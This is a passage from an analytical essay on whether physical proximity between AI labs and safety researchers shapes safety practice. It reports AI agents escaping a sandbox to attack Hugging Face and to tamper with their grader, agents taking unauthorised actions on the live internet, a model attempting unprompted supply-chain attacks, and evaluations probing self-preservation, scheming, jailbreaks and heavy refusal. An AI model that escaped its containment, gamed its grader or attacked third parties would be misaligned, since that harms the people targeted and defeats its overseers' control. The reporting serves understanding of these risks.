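More productive companies may simply attract better-connected recruits. To account for this, the researchers used differences in how strictly states enforce non-competes, which affect hiring for reasons unrelated to any one company's quality. The effect remained positive, and the overall pattern barely changed when they left out companies based in California. Many of the companies had also hired from other states. AI workers evidently carry knowledge well beyond one hub, though the researchers did not measure whether it spreads better over short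 distances.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that the gains come mainly from hiring people who worked at "flat" firms, those with few layers of management. This is doubtful because of how they measure flatness. They divide a firm's number of employees by its number of management levels, and they recognise at most 12 levels. A company with 60,000 employees and 12 levels scores 5,000, while a start-up with 50 employees and five levels scores 10. Large firms therefore nearly always count as flat, so the result may only mean that people from large firms are valuable recruits.

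The study is also a poor guide to frontier labs. The hiring companies were all public, so they include Google's parent company but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and most of the AI workers had much more ordinary jobs than training frontier models. We also can't tell from higher sales whether a new employee improved a safety test.

### Talk between rivals

Knowledge can also pass between labs without anyone changing jobs. A June 2025 Wall Street Journal report, excerpted in Law in Action's *Can AI Do That?*, describes how some people at competing labs have shared houses in San Francisco and discussed papers at home, looking for hints of the next breakthrough. It also describes researchers who met Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about a job and privately compared gossip about the company's chances.

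Sharing a house, unlike changing jobs, requires researchers to live in the same city. Shared housing fits the evidence from Silicon Valley that unplanned meetings help ideas spread between firms. But the Journal describes housemates discussing papers, and anyone can read a published paper. The advantage of living together may be learning which of the many new papers researchers at rival labs take seriously.

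In *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that AI labs guarded their most important methods badly, that too many employees had access to them, and that people talked about them at San Francisco parties. He had worked at one of these labs, OpenAI, until it dismissed him that spring over an alleged leak. He disputed its account. The essays give no count of leaks, and labs may have tightened their security since.

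Aschenbrenner mainly feared that China would steal the labs' methods, and he wanted labs to restrict access to information far more tightly. Tighter restrictions would probably also reduce informal safety warnings, since an employee who is afraid to discuss her work socially will not mention a failed test either. California's whistleblower protections cover lab employees who report certain grave dangers to the authorities, but not those who tell a friend at a rival lab.

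### What moves did for safety

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 after disagreements about OpenAI's direction. They included Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice-president of research; his sister Daniela; Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks; and Tom Brown, the lead author of the paper on GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. They brought expertise in safety and in building large models to Anthropic, and California law prevented OpenAI from using non-competes to stop them.

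The new lab gave safety researchers another place to work and published research that other labs could use. It also became another competitor at the frontier, and OpenAI lost some of its most senior safety staff. OpenAI could hire replacements from far away as well as nearby. In early 2021, it hired Jan Leike, a safety researcher who had been at DeepMind in London.

By 2023, Leike co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems more capable than people. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month.

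OpenAI broke up the team and put co-founder John Schulman in charge of the work. In August, Schulman left for Anthropic too, so OpenAI had lost two successive leaders of the same safety work to one rival in about three months.

Anthropic gained less new knowledge from these moves than one might expect. Leike planned to keep studying whether a weaker AI system can supervise a stronger one, but his team at OpenAI had already published a paper on that in December 2023. Anthropic mainly gained his judgment and his ability to attract other researchers. It already had many safety researchers, so the moves concentrated expertise more than they spread it. The same people might have made a larger difference at a lab with hardly any safety staff.

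How much OpenAI's safety work lost depends on what would have happened if Leike had stayed. If the team was as short of computing power as he claimed, he might have achieved little there, and his move to a lab that would support the work was a gain overall. If OpenAI would have given the team more computing power later, the break-up destroyed a group that had taken time to build. Axios similarly notes that research teams depend on trust and long collaboration.

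A move can also take someone out of safety work. Weng led OpenAI's safety teams before she left in 2024 and helped found Thinking Machines Lab. The Information reported, according to Axios, that she was returning to OpenAI to work on using AI to improve later AI systems. Her experience could make that work safer, but she would no longer run the safety teams.

Being able to change labs easily also gives safety staff some leverage over their current employer. If researchers can join a competitor across town within weeks, a lab that neglects their work risks losing them, and they can say publicly why they left. OpenAI's board set up a new safety and security committee less than two weeks after Leike resigned. But OpenAI had also just begun training its next frontier model and may have planned the committee anyway.

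## OpenAI and Anthropic as rivals in one city

OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay and Anthropic's offices on Howard Street are less than two miles apart. The companies compete for customers and for safety researchers, including Leike and Schulman, who both left OpenAI for Anthropic. If being neighbours helps labs cooperate on safety, or makes them hurry, the effect should be clearer in these two than in most others. Google DeepMind in London and Meta in Menlo Park provide a comparison.

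### Testing each other's models

In June and early July 2025, each lab ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results on 27 August. They mainly tested for misalignment, a model's tendency to act against the wishes of its developers or users.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic used a version of Claude as an automated tester. It played the user in thousands of conversations based on invented situations, some 80 turns long. Claude Opus 4 then scored the conversations, nearly always without the tested model's name attached, and the researchers also reviewed results themselves. OpenAI mostly reran tests it already used on its own models (OpenAI, 2025). In one, the testers hid a password in a model's instructions and tried to trick the model into revealing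 it.

| | Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models | OpenAI's tests of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Behaviour tested | Helping with crimes, flattering users, whistleblowing, self-preservation, undermining oversight | Following the right instructions, resisting attempts to bypass safeguards, inventing facts, scheming |
| Better results | o3 did as well as Claude or better overall | Claude matched or slightly beat o3 at protecting hidden instructions |
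| Worse results | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with clearly harmful requests | Safeguards were easier to bypass than those of o3 and o4-mini; Claude refused up to 70% of questions in tests for invented facts |

Each lab tested the other's models through the API, the interface that outside programmers use, and each relaxed some of its safety filters for the other. Anthropic could not see the private reasoning of OpenAI's models, so it left out tests that depend on it. Both labs warned against exact comparisons because each knew its own models better. For instance, OpenAI's staff had written some of the trick prompts to defeat OpenAI's models, which probably helped Claude's scores.

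Personal acquaintance may have made the exercise easier to arrange, but a lab in London could have done all of the same testing over the same API.

The effect on safety practice is less clear. The models were already public, so the results could not delay their release. OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-5, flattered users less and was better at refusing harmful requests, but it launched GPT-5 in early August and said Anthropic's findings broadly matched its existing research priorities. Bowman and colleagues say the work helped Anthropic improve its testing tools, the clearest change either lab described.

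On 1 August, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, while still allowing access for safety evaluations.

### A private channel for warnings

The labs also share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that the industry set up in July 2023. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All the members signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025 (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*).

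Members of the Frontier Model Forum can tell each other about flaws in their models, such as prompts that bypass safeguards, and about attempts to break into or manipulate their systems. They can also share evidence that a model has a dangerous ability, such as helping to develop biological weapons. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged safety protocols and collections of prompts that bypass safeguards, and that the exchange has helped the Forum write guidance on cyber and biological risks. It does not name any safeguard that a lab changed or release that a lab delayed as a result.

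A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the Forum's full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether or how the Forum enforces it. The commenter thinks a private channel could still be useful, since a lab's lawyers may let it send rivals research that they would not let it publish.

Sharing warnings through the Frontier Model Forum depends much less on location than sharing them between friends. Amazon and Microsoft, in the Seattle area, have the same formal right to a warning as OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco. But xAI, in Palo Alto, is not a member, so it could miss a warning despite being near those two labs. The Forum plans to try sharing information with frontier companies that are not members.

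Competition law limits how far such cooperation can go. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that courts treat an agreement that only restricts output as illegal, whatever its motive. If the restriction is part of a legitimate collaboration, courts weigh its benefits against the harm to competition. Labs that fund safety research together but set their own release dates therefore face much less legal risk than labs that agree to slow down.

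Companies also have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. The Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines in December 2024, and the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In a May issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer legal protection for companies that share information.

Competition law probably reduces what neighbouring labs can gain from informal contact. A researcher can warn a friend at another lab about a misleading test with little legal risk, but if two chief executives agreed over dinner to delay their next models, a court could treat the agreement as evidence of a cartel.

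### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first well-known safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels based loosely on the biosafety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities exceeded what the safeguards for its level could handle. That December, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in four areas, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

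The idea appeared at OpenAI, across town, after three months and at Google DeepMind, in London, after eight. This order fits the theory that safety practices reach neighbours first, but other explanations fit at least as well. Anthropic's policy was publicly available on its website. The British government had also asked the leading labs, including these three, to publish their safety policies before its AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. OpenAI announced a team to work on its framework in October 2023. Google DeepMind published its own framework four days before a second summit, in Seoul, where 16 companies from several continents promised to write similar documents.

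Proximity may have mattered more before the first framework appeared. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals, the Berkeley evaluator now called METR, for its help with that framework.

The frameworks changed safety practice, at least on paper, but rivalry also shaped their commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework to say that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. That clause applies equally to competitors in San Francisco and in Hangzhou.

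### Releases on the same day

On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. The two labs had shared launch dates before. OpenAI announced GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, the day Anthropic launched Claude, and on 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1.

OpenAI and Anthropic would sometimes launch models on the same day by chance. Stanford HAI's list for 2025 has 19 models from OpenAI and 7 from Anthropic. If OpenAI had launched its 19 on separate working days chosen at random from about 250, each Anthropic launch would have had a 7.6% chance (19 ÷ 250) of falling on one of those days. The chance of at least one same-day launch would have been about 42% (1 − 0.924^7), and the chance of at least one Anthropic launch within a day of an OpenAI launch would have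 been about 80%.

These estimates are rough. OpenAI often releases several models together, which makes a shared release date less likely, but both labs avoid holidays and prefer some weekdays, which makes one more likely. Still, a single shared date is weak evidence that either lab reacted to the other.

Even if a lab deliberately timed a launch to match its rival's, that would not show that it skipped safety work, since it may have finished testing weeks earlier and held the model back. To show that rivalry harmed safety, a researcher would need each lab's original launch date, the tests it planned and the tests it finished. Labs seldom publish all of these.

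Matching launch dates would not show that location mattered either. Google DeepMind, which is based in London, also announced Genie 3, a model that generates interacti​ve worlds, on 5 August 2025. A lab could learn of a rival's unannounced launch through gossip in San Francisco, but it could also hear from a journalist or a shared customer in another city.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks on their own, in an isolated sandbox meant to keep them off the internet. About 1,200 agents escaped, according to Holland & Knight, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also tried to break into the system that was grading them.

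Hugging Face disclosed the attack on Thursday 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI admitted this the following Tuesday. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* reports that OpenAI had also been in touch with the American government and law enforcement. It mentions no private warning to other labs, though one could have gone through the Frontier Model Forum without the public knowing.

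OpenAI could have given a warning earlier. Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* describes the company's August report, which dates the models' first access to the open internet to 26 May. An OpenAI team noticed at the time. Hugging Face announced the attack about seven weeks later, and a neighbouring lab running similar tests could have used those weeks to check its own sandboxes. It is unknown whether any of that lab's staff heard about the problem from friends at OpenAI.

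The information that other labs are known to have received came through public channels. OpenAI posted early details in July, shared more findings at a cybersecurity conference in early August and published a full report later that month. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) notes that other AI companies later disclosed worrying incidents of their own. Labs could read all of these disclosures regardless of where they were located.

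Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with the labs' publicly available proprietary models, but their safety filters blocked its requests, so it used a Chinese model instead.

After the incident, OpenAI paused part of its training and improved how it monitors models in development. An accident inside the lab forced these changes, so they do not show that OpenAI's neighbours influenced it.

### Amodei's essay and Altman's reply

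On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI was increasingly speeding up the development of better AI, and the Hugging Face incident had shown how a group of agents could behave. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the entire internet.

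Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of work on preventing misalignment could greatly reduce the risk. His plan started with outside evaluators working inside each lab, a step Anthropic took on its own. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach a deal with authoritarian ones.

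"Pacing the frontier" is also the title of an open letter from lab employees, which Amodei linked to. He did not list the letter among his reasons, so it is unclear how much staff pressure influenced him.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. He added that pacing had been a main topic inside the company for weeks. Amodei wanted the government to grant a narrow legal waiver so that labs could hold certain safety discussions, but Altman wrote on Sunday that the labs did not need to wait for one, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*.

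Six days after the essay appeared, four paying subscribers to the labs' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They argued that the public statements of 12 September amounted to an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They did not object to the companies asking for regulation or for an exemption. American courts do not usually treat similar public statements alone as proof of an agreement, so the subscribers will probably need more evidence.

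Regulators may not be sympathetic to the labs either. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, warned the public to be deeply suspicious of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law, according to Mediafax's *Zuckerberg se opune ideii de a încetini dezvoltarea AI*.

Amodei and Altman did not need to be near each other for their exchange, which took place in an essay and on X. They may have talked privately first, but the public record does not show it.

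### Whether location predicts a lab's position

In their public responses, other Bay Area leaders were no more willing to join the agreement than leaders elsewhere. They should have been more willing if the shared city explained the agreement.

| Leader | Company and headquarters | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic, San Francisco | Proposed a coordinated slowdown |
| Sam Altman | OpenAI, San Francisco | Agreed, and saw no need to wait for a legal exemption |
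| Elon Musk | SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), Palo Alto | Agreed |
| Mark Zuckerberg | Meta, Menlo Park | Rejected it; each lab should set its own pace |
| Demis Hassabis | Google DeepMind, London | Agreed with the direction; the details needed work |
| Satya Nadella | Microsoft, Redmond | Backed outside auditors; wanted wider participation and open models |
| Aidan Gomez | Cohere, Toronto | Called the group a cartel |

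Hassabis, more than 5,000 miles away, was closer to Amodei's view than Zuckerberg was. Google DeepMind, London's best-known lab, was also looking to the American government for solutions. Hassabis pointed to its proposal for an industry standards body that would work with federal agencies and national laboratories.

Zuckerberg's position differed less than the table suggests. He supported independent evaluators and said Meta had delayed its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*). He objected to labs acting together. In the full post (in ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా*, 2026), he argued that labs already have good reasons to be careful, because customers will avoid models that disobey them and courts can hold companies liable for harm.

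David Sacks, a technology investor and frequent critic of Amodei, similarly asked why labs needed the government's help to slow down when nothing stopped them from doing it themselves. Amodei answers that commercial pressure stops them, since a lab that slows down alone risks losing ground to the others. The delays at Meta and OpenAI show that a lab can sometimes pause by itself, but both lasted weeks or months, and Amodei hoped for a year or more.

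A lab's competitive standing may explain its view on slowing AI development better than its location does. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company that is still catching up has more to lose from limits on progress. By mid-October, Forlini (2026) was reporting in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta had caught up and that its success had ended hopes of a coordinated slowdown.

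Musk does not fit this explanation well, since he agreed even though his company was not in the lead. But he also had a commercial interest, as Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. Seven executives are too few to separate motives like these from geography, and a company gives up almost nothing by posting support on X.

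Ordinary staff at the two labs may agree more than their leaders do. In a New York congressional primary in June, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed Alex Bores, a candidate who supported the right of states to regulate AI safety. But the OpenAI employees who gave most to politics donated hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him, which put them on the same side as Anthropic's staff and executives. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, report the donations but do not test whether living in the same city influenced them. It may instead be that people who choose to work at either lab already think alike.

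### A march and a picnic

The two offices are close enough for campaigners to visit both in an afternoon. On 17 September, dozens of protesters walked from OpenAI to Anthropic and then to City Hall. They wanted a pause in developing more powerful AI and a global treaty, and asked the city to declare a local state of emergency, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears*. They also urged staff at both labs to resign. Anthropic's offices are next to the site of Dreamforce, a technology conference that brought about 43,000 people to the city that week. Altman and Amodei were among the speakers.

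Dony Christie, who organises events for people concerned about AI safety, tried a friendlier approach. He held a picnic in China Basin Park because it lies between the two offices, and he hoped people from the labs might meet there and "work out a deal". A couple of dozen people came during the afternoon, from start-ups, large technology companies, research non-profits and activist groups. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* does not identify any of them as an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic. Elliot Callender, a guest who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, argued with a software researcher about whether better engineering could make AI safe.

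Neither event has a known effect on safety practice. Five days before the march, both labs had already promised to admit outside evaluators, so the march cannot have caused those promises. OpenAI paused training again later in September, but Fortune linked that decision to another escape from a sandbox. Protests could still influence employees slowly, for example by making some more willing to object at work or to leave, and that would be hard to see from outside.

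## Safety researchers in Berkeley and London

Berkeley and London are the two main centres of independent safety research, meaning research done at non-profits, universities and government bodies rather than at frontier labs. In Berkeley, some people from the labs share an office with people from outside groups. Smaller groups work in Oxford, Cambridge, Washington, Boston, Toronto, New York and Singapore.

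### Shared offices and training programmes

Constellation, a non-profit, runs a shared office for safety researchers in downtown Berkeley. Its job advertisements *Site Operations Lead* and *Program Coordinator (UX)* describe five floors of an office building, used each week by over 200 people from dozens of organisations in academia, industry, government and the non-profit sector. Around 2024, Constellation gave the weekly number as over 100. It chooses its members, serves them lunch and dinner, and holds weekly talks. The San Francisco labs are about half an hour away by train.

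Constellation also trains researchers through its Astra Fellowship, which brings them to the Berkeley office for five months and pairs them with senior advisers. Fellows receive $8,400 a month and about $15,000 a month for computing, according to *Astra Fellowship*. The same staff support the fellowships that Anthropic and OpenAI run for outside researchers, so the labs' recruits pass through the network too.

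FAR.AI, a research non-profit, runs a second shared office nearby called FAR.Labs. It hosts visitors free for up to four weeks and charges longer-term members enough to cover its costs (*Programs*). London has a similar office, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), which opened in September 2023. Its early residents included Apollo Research, an evaluator, and the training organisations ARENA and BlueDot Impact (*Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*). In 2025, the policy research group GovAI also opened a London office and experimented with letting others work there.

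Many newcomers come to Berkeley or London through MATS, a research fellowship that lasts about three months. Each cohort has roughly 120 fellows and 100 mentors, and the mentors come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and similar organisations. MATS pays for housing, food and travel, and in 2026 it moved to three cohorts a year. Most of the summer 2026 fellows were due to work in Berkeley. Those with British mentors were due to work in London, which was also the fallback for anyone who could not get an American visa, according to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*.

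MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. By the time *Apply to MATS 9.0* appeared, more than 200 alumni had jobs at labs, evaluators and other safety organisations, and about a tenth of the earlier alumni had founded organisations. These figures are high, but MATS selects people who already want to enter the field, and some of them would have entered it without MATS. According to an analysis of a 2025 survey by MATS, engaged and successful alumni were overrepresented among the 123 who answered.

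### How many people work on safety

The labs do not publish how many of their staff work on safety. When they refused to tell a Bloomberg columnist, she asked Glass.ai, a London data company, to estimate the number. Glass.ai's software searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles. It found 373 full-time safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, as the columnist reported in Mint in March 2026. They made up about 3.4% of the four labs' combined workforce of more than 11,000, and 119 of them worked at Anthropic.

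OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none offered a better figure. xAI did not reply. Anthropic argued that all its main teams do safety work, so a search for dedicated staff misses many people whose daily job is reducing risk. This is a reasonable objection to any count that relies on public job descriptions. But Glass.ai also included fellows on temporary contracts and people who report bugs to the labs for a reward, which would make its total too high.

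A September 2025 count put the wider field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 620 in technical research and 489 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its compiler used an AI search tool to find safety organisations, then visited their websites and estimated how many staff worked on safety. The total is about 1,000 without the labs' own teams.

The compiler probably missed many people, especially academics and Chinese researchers who study safety without calling it that. The list also double-counts Apart Research, with 10 staff in one entry and 40 in another. It includes 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, about a third of the number Glass.ai found there six months later. Anthropic was growing quickly, but most of that gap must come from different definitions of safety work.

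The list has no addresses, but by a rough calculation, its seven main Berkeley organisations, including METR, MATS and FAR.AI, have about 110 of the technical staff. The five main London ones have about 120, of whom 80 work for Google DeepMind or the UK government's AI Security Institute, so London has fewer independent researchers than its total suggests. Berkeley's independent researchers mostly work for small non-profits.

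### What people gain by working together

New safety researchers need supervision, and few people in the field have enough experience to give it. By one estimate, 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete safety fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as worked in the whole field a year earlier. Sharing an office lets each mentor support more fellows, because a fellow who is stuck can ask someone at the next desk.

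Joseph Miller, an engineer at FAR.AI, was planning follow-up work on a paper by Arthur Conmy when he visited LISA. Conmy was there too, so Miller could ask him questions directly (LISA's *Testimonials Visiting Researchers*). Miller found this useful even though he already had the paper, which is consistent with the study of inventors' deaths.

Hiring is easier as well. According to LISA's *Testimonials Member Organisations*, one group of MATS fellows worked from the London office, where one found a job with a resident organisation and several others started projects with people they had not worked closely with before. Constellation and Redwood Research ran a one-month machine learning course for 75 people, and over 20% of them later took full-time jobs at Anthropic, METR, OpenAI and similar employers. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, credits MATS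 with the company's existence.

Conversation may matter most for ideas that nobody has written down. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a 2024 interview study published by FAR.AI, starts from the view that many of the field's ideas exist only in people's heads and in "lunchtime conversations at AI labs and coworking spaces". The interviewer gave this as a reason for the study but did not try to measure it.

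Constellation's *Network & Research* claims that some papers exist only because their authors met in its office, but it does not name the papers. It also quotes Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, who calls his talks with researchers at Constellation essential to forming his views on how AI could cause harm and which safety research matters most. These conversations evidently influenced someone who now works at a lab, but Marks does not say where the other researchers worked or mention any test or release that changed as a result.

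Nearly all of this evidence comes from testimonials that Constellation, LISA and MATS chose in order to attract members, applicants and donors, so it leaves out visitors who learned nothing.

### The argument for more hubs

Some people in the field want shared offices, mainly for mid-career professionals, in cities that have many engineers but no safety hub, such as Seattle, Austin, Denver, Atlanta and Montreal. A new graduate can move to Berkeley for a fellowship, but a 45-year-old security engineer in Denver may have a mortgage and a partner with a job there. Many safety employers require or strongly prefer relocation, so the field may lose her even if she is convinced that the work matters. A local office could give her colleagues, a desk for remote work, and possibly a local employer.

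Moving is only one of the obstacles to entering the field. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* also lists unfamiliarity with the field, few professional contacts, and the risk to income and reputation. An office in Denver would provide contacts but not protect anyone's income. Short visits might provide some of the same benefits more cheaply. The organisers of one workshop planned to bring experienced professionals to Berkeley for three days in September 2026 to meet possible employers and collaborators.

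Setting up a hub is also expensive and difficult, and the people who could do it well have other valuable work. A new office needs researchers, but they have little reason to come until others are there. It especially needs mentors, because a hub full of beginners would offer little of what makes Constellation useful.

Sceptics also worry that new hubs would draw people away from the places where they would achieve most. The net effect depends on who comes. Suppose an office in Seattle attracts 10 people who would otherwise not have worked on safety and 20 who would have moved to Berkeley, and that everyone achieves a fraction *d* less in Seattle than in Berkeley. The field gains 10(1 − *d*) from the first group and loses 20*d* from the second, so it benefits overall if *d* is below one third.

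Moretti's estimate of a 23% loss for computer scientists, though doubtful, would meet that condition. But if the office attracted 40 people who would otherwise have gone to Berkeley, the limit would fall to one fifth, below Moretti's estimate, and the office would do harm. Nobody has counted how many users of the smaller hubs were new to the field.

Members of the field have suggested matching similar organisations in the Bay Area and England and comparing their research. There are too few organisations for this to work well. Researchers also choose where they live, so a difference in output might only reflect differences between the researchers in each place.

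### Whether safety researchers think alike

Supporters of new hubs also argue that too much concentration leads to groupthink. The Brookings study gave a similar warning about the Bay Area's AI industry as a whole. The best available evidence is *Big Picture AI Safety*, which interviewed 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. Eight thought the field was too insular, and four thought its members did not think independently enough. One suspected that many people defer to others without realising it.

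Yet the same 17 people disagreed about fundamental questions. Not everyone discussed every topic, so the numbers in each row below do not add up to 17.

| Question | One view | The opposing view |
|---|---|---|
| Will the first human-level AI resemble today's language models? | 7 roughly yes | 4 roughly no |
| Is takeover by a misaligned AI a plausible route to disaster? | 7 accepted this to some degree | 2 disagreed |
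| Will progress become extremely fast once AI can do AI research? | 4 thought it likely | 1 thought it unlikely |
| Is it right to campaign for a pause in AI development? | 1 in favour | 3 against |

The interviewer concluded that the field was more divided than outsiders might think. But the interviewer chose people partly for their different opinions and asked them to set aside what others believed, which weakens the interviews as evidence of diversity. Everyone in the sample also took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the study could not show whether the field wrongly ignores people who do not.

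The experts who complained about insularity were concerned about neglect of AI ethics, academic research and the social sciences, and about jargon that puts newcomers off. These complaints had little to do with geography, since a group spread over ten cities could have all of these faults if its members read the same websites. The study did not compare people in different places, so it cannot show whether sharing an office makes researchers agree.

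People often say that London and the Bay Area have different priorities, and supporters of more hubs think the resulting debate improves the work in both. Nobody appears to have tested this, but it is plausible because many of London's safety researchers work for the government or Google DeepMind and may well worry about different problems from researchers at a Berkeley non-profit.

The two communities also share people and money. MATS trains fellows in both cities with mentors from the same labs. Constellation employs a former member of the UK AI Security Institute and the person who built up MATS's London programme. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, recommended a £1.27 million grant to LISA in March 2025 (Open Philanthropy, *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). Under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it also supplied the $12 million from which FAR.AI makes research grants. Researchers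 in a new city might not think more independently if they depend on the same funder.

A survey could test the claim by asking researchers the same questions when they join a shared office and again a year later, and comparing their answers with those of similar researchers who work elsewhere. If the first group's answers converged more, the office would be the likely cause. A one-time survey could not show this, because people who already agree may choose to work together.

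### The UK AI Security Institute as a test of distance

Evaluators that need access to unreleased models have more reason than most safety organizations to be near the labs. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is in London, more than 5,000 miles from the headquarters of OpenAI and Anthropic. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed in February 2025.

In May 2024, the UK government announced that its AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) would open an office in San Francisco that summer. The institute's *Announcing our San Francisco office* gives three reasons: to hire more talented people, to work closely with the American AI Safety Institute, and to engage with other AI researchers. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, also wanted to be in contact with the world's largest labs, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute to set up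 in San Francisco*. The institute had just over 30 technical staff in London at the time.

Hiring is the most convincing of these reasons, because it is hard to persuade Bay Area engineers to move to London for a civil service salary. Working with the American institute seems a weaker reason to be in San Francisco, since the institute's parent agency has its headquarters in Maryland.

Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading labs had not let the institute test their models before release, and that Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had come closest to doing so. This fits the idea that evaluators get better access to nearby labs. By the end of the year, though, the institute and its American counterpart had jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. The institute's planned San Francisco office may have helped, but so may the testing agreements both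 labs signed with the American government that August.

The institute has since tested many of the most capable models. In 2026, it measured how well several could hack, using 95 short tasks and simulated computer networks. On average, GPT-5.5 passed 71.4% of the expert-level tasks, Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 2 of 10 attempts.

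In September, the UK AI Security Institute published tests of whether GPT-6 Astra would carry out supply-chain attacks without being asked to. In such attacks, an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* explains that the targets were simulated volunteers who maintain free software. The institute found that Astra carried out these unprompted attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models.

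For these tests, OpenAI gave the institute a prerelease version of Astra and switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking requests. An evaluator on another continent can therefore have much deeper access than ordinary customers if the lab agrees. Evaluators do not need the lab's agreement to test open-weight models. The UK AI Security Institute found DeepSeek's V4-Pro about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier, and it could have run that test anywhere with enough computing power.

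Access of this kind is also dangerous. During another hacking test in the summer of 2026, the UK AI Security Institute discovered that agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people and organisations. This happened in 10 of the challenge's 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with its hacking classifiers off. It contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. On 1 October, it described changes to the security of its tests, so safety practice did change, though at the evaluator and because of an accident.

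The effect of the institute's findings on the labs is less clear. OpenAI had already started releasing Astra when the results came out on 28 September, so publication could not have delayed the launch. The institute may have shared its findings privately before then.

The institute is also unusual because a national government backs it. A lab has more to gain from pleasing a government than from pleasing a small non-profit, so a small non-profit 5,000 miles away might not get the same access. All three labs also have researchers in London, so the city is not isolated from them.

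### The British government as host and tester

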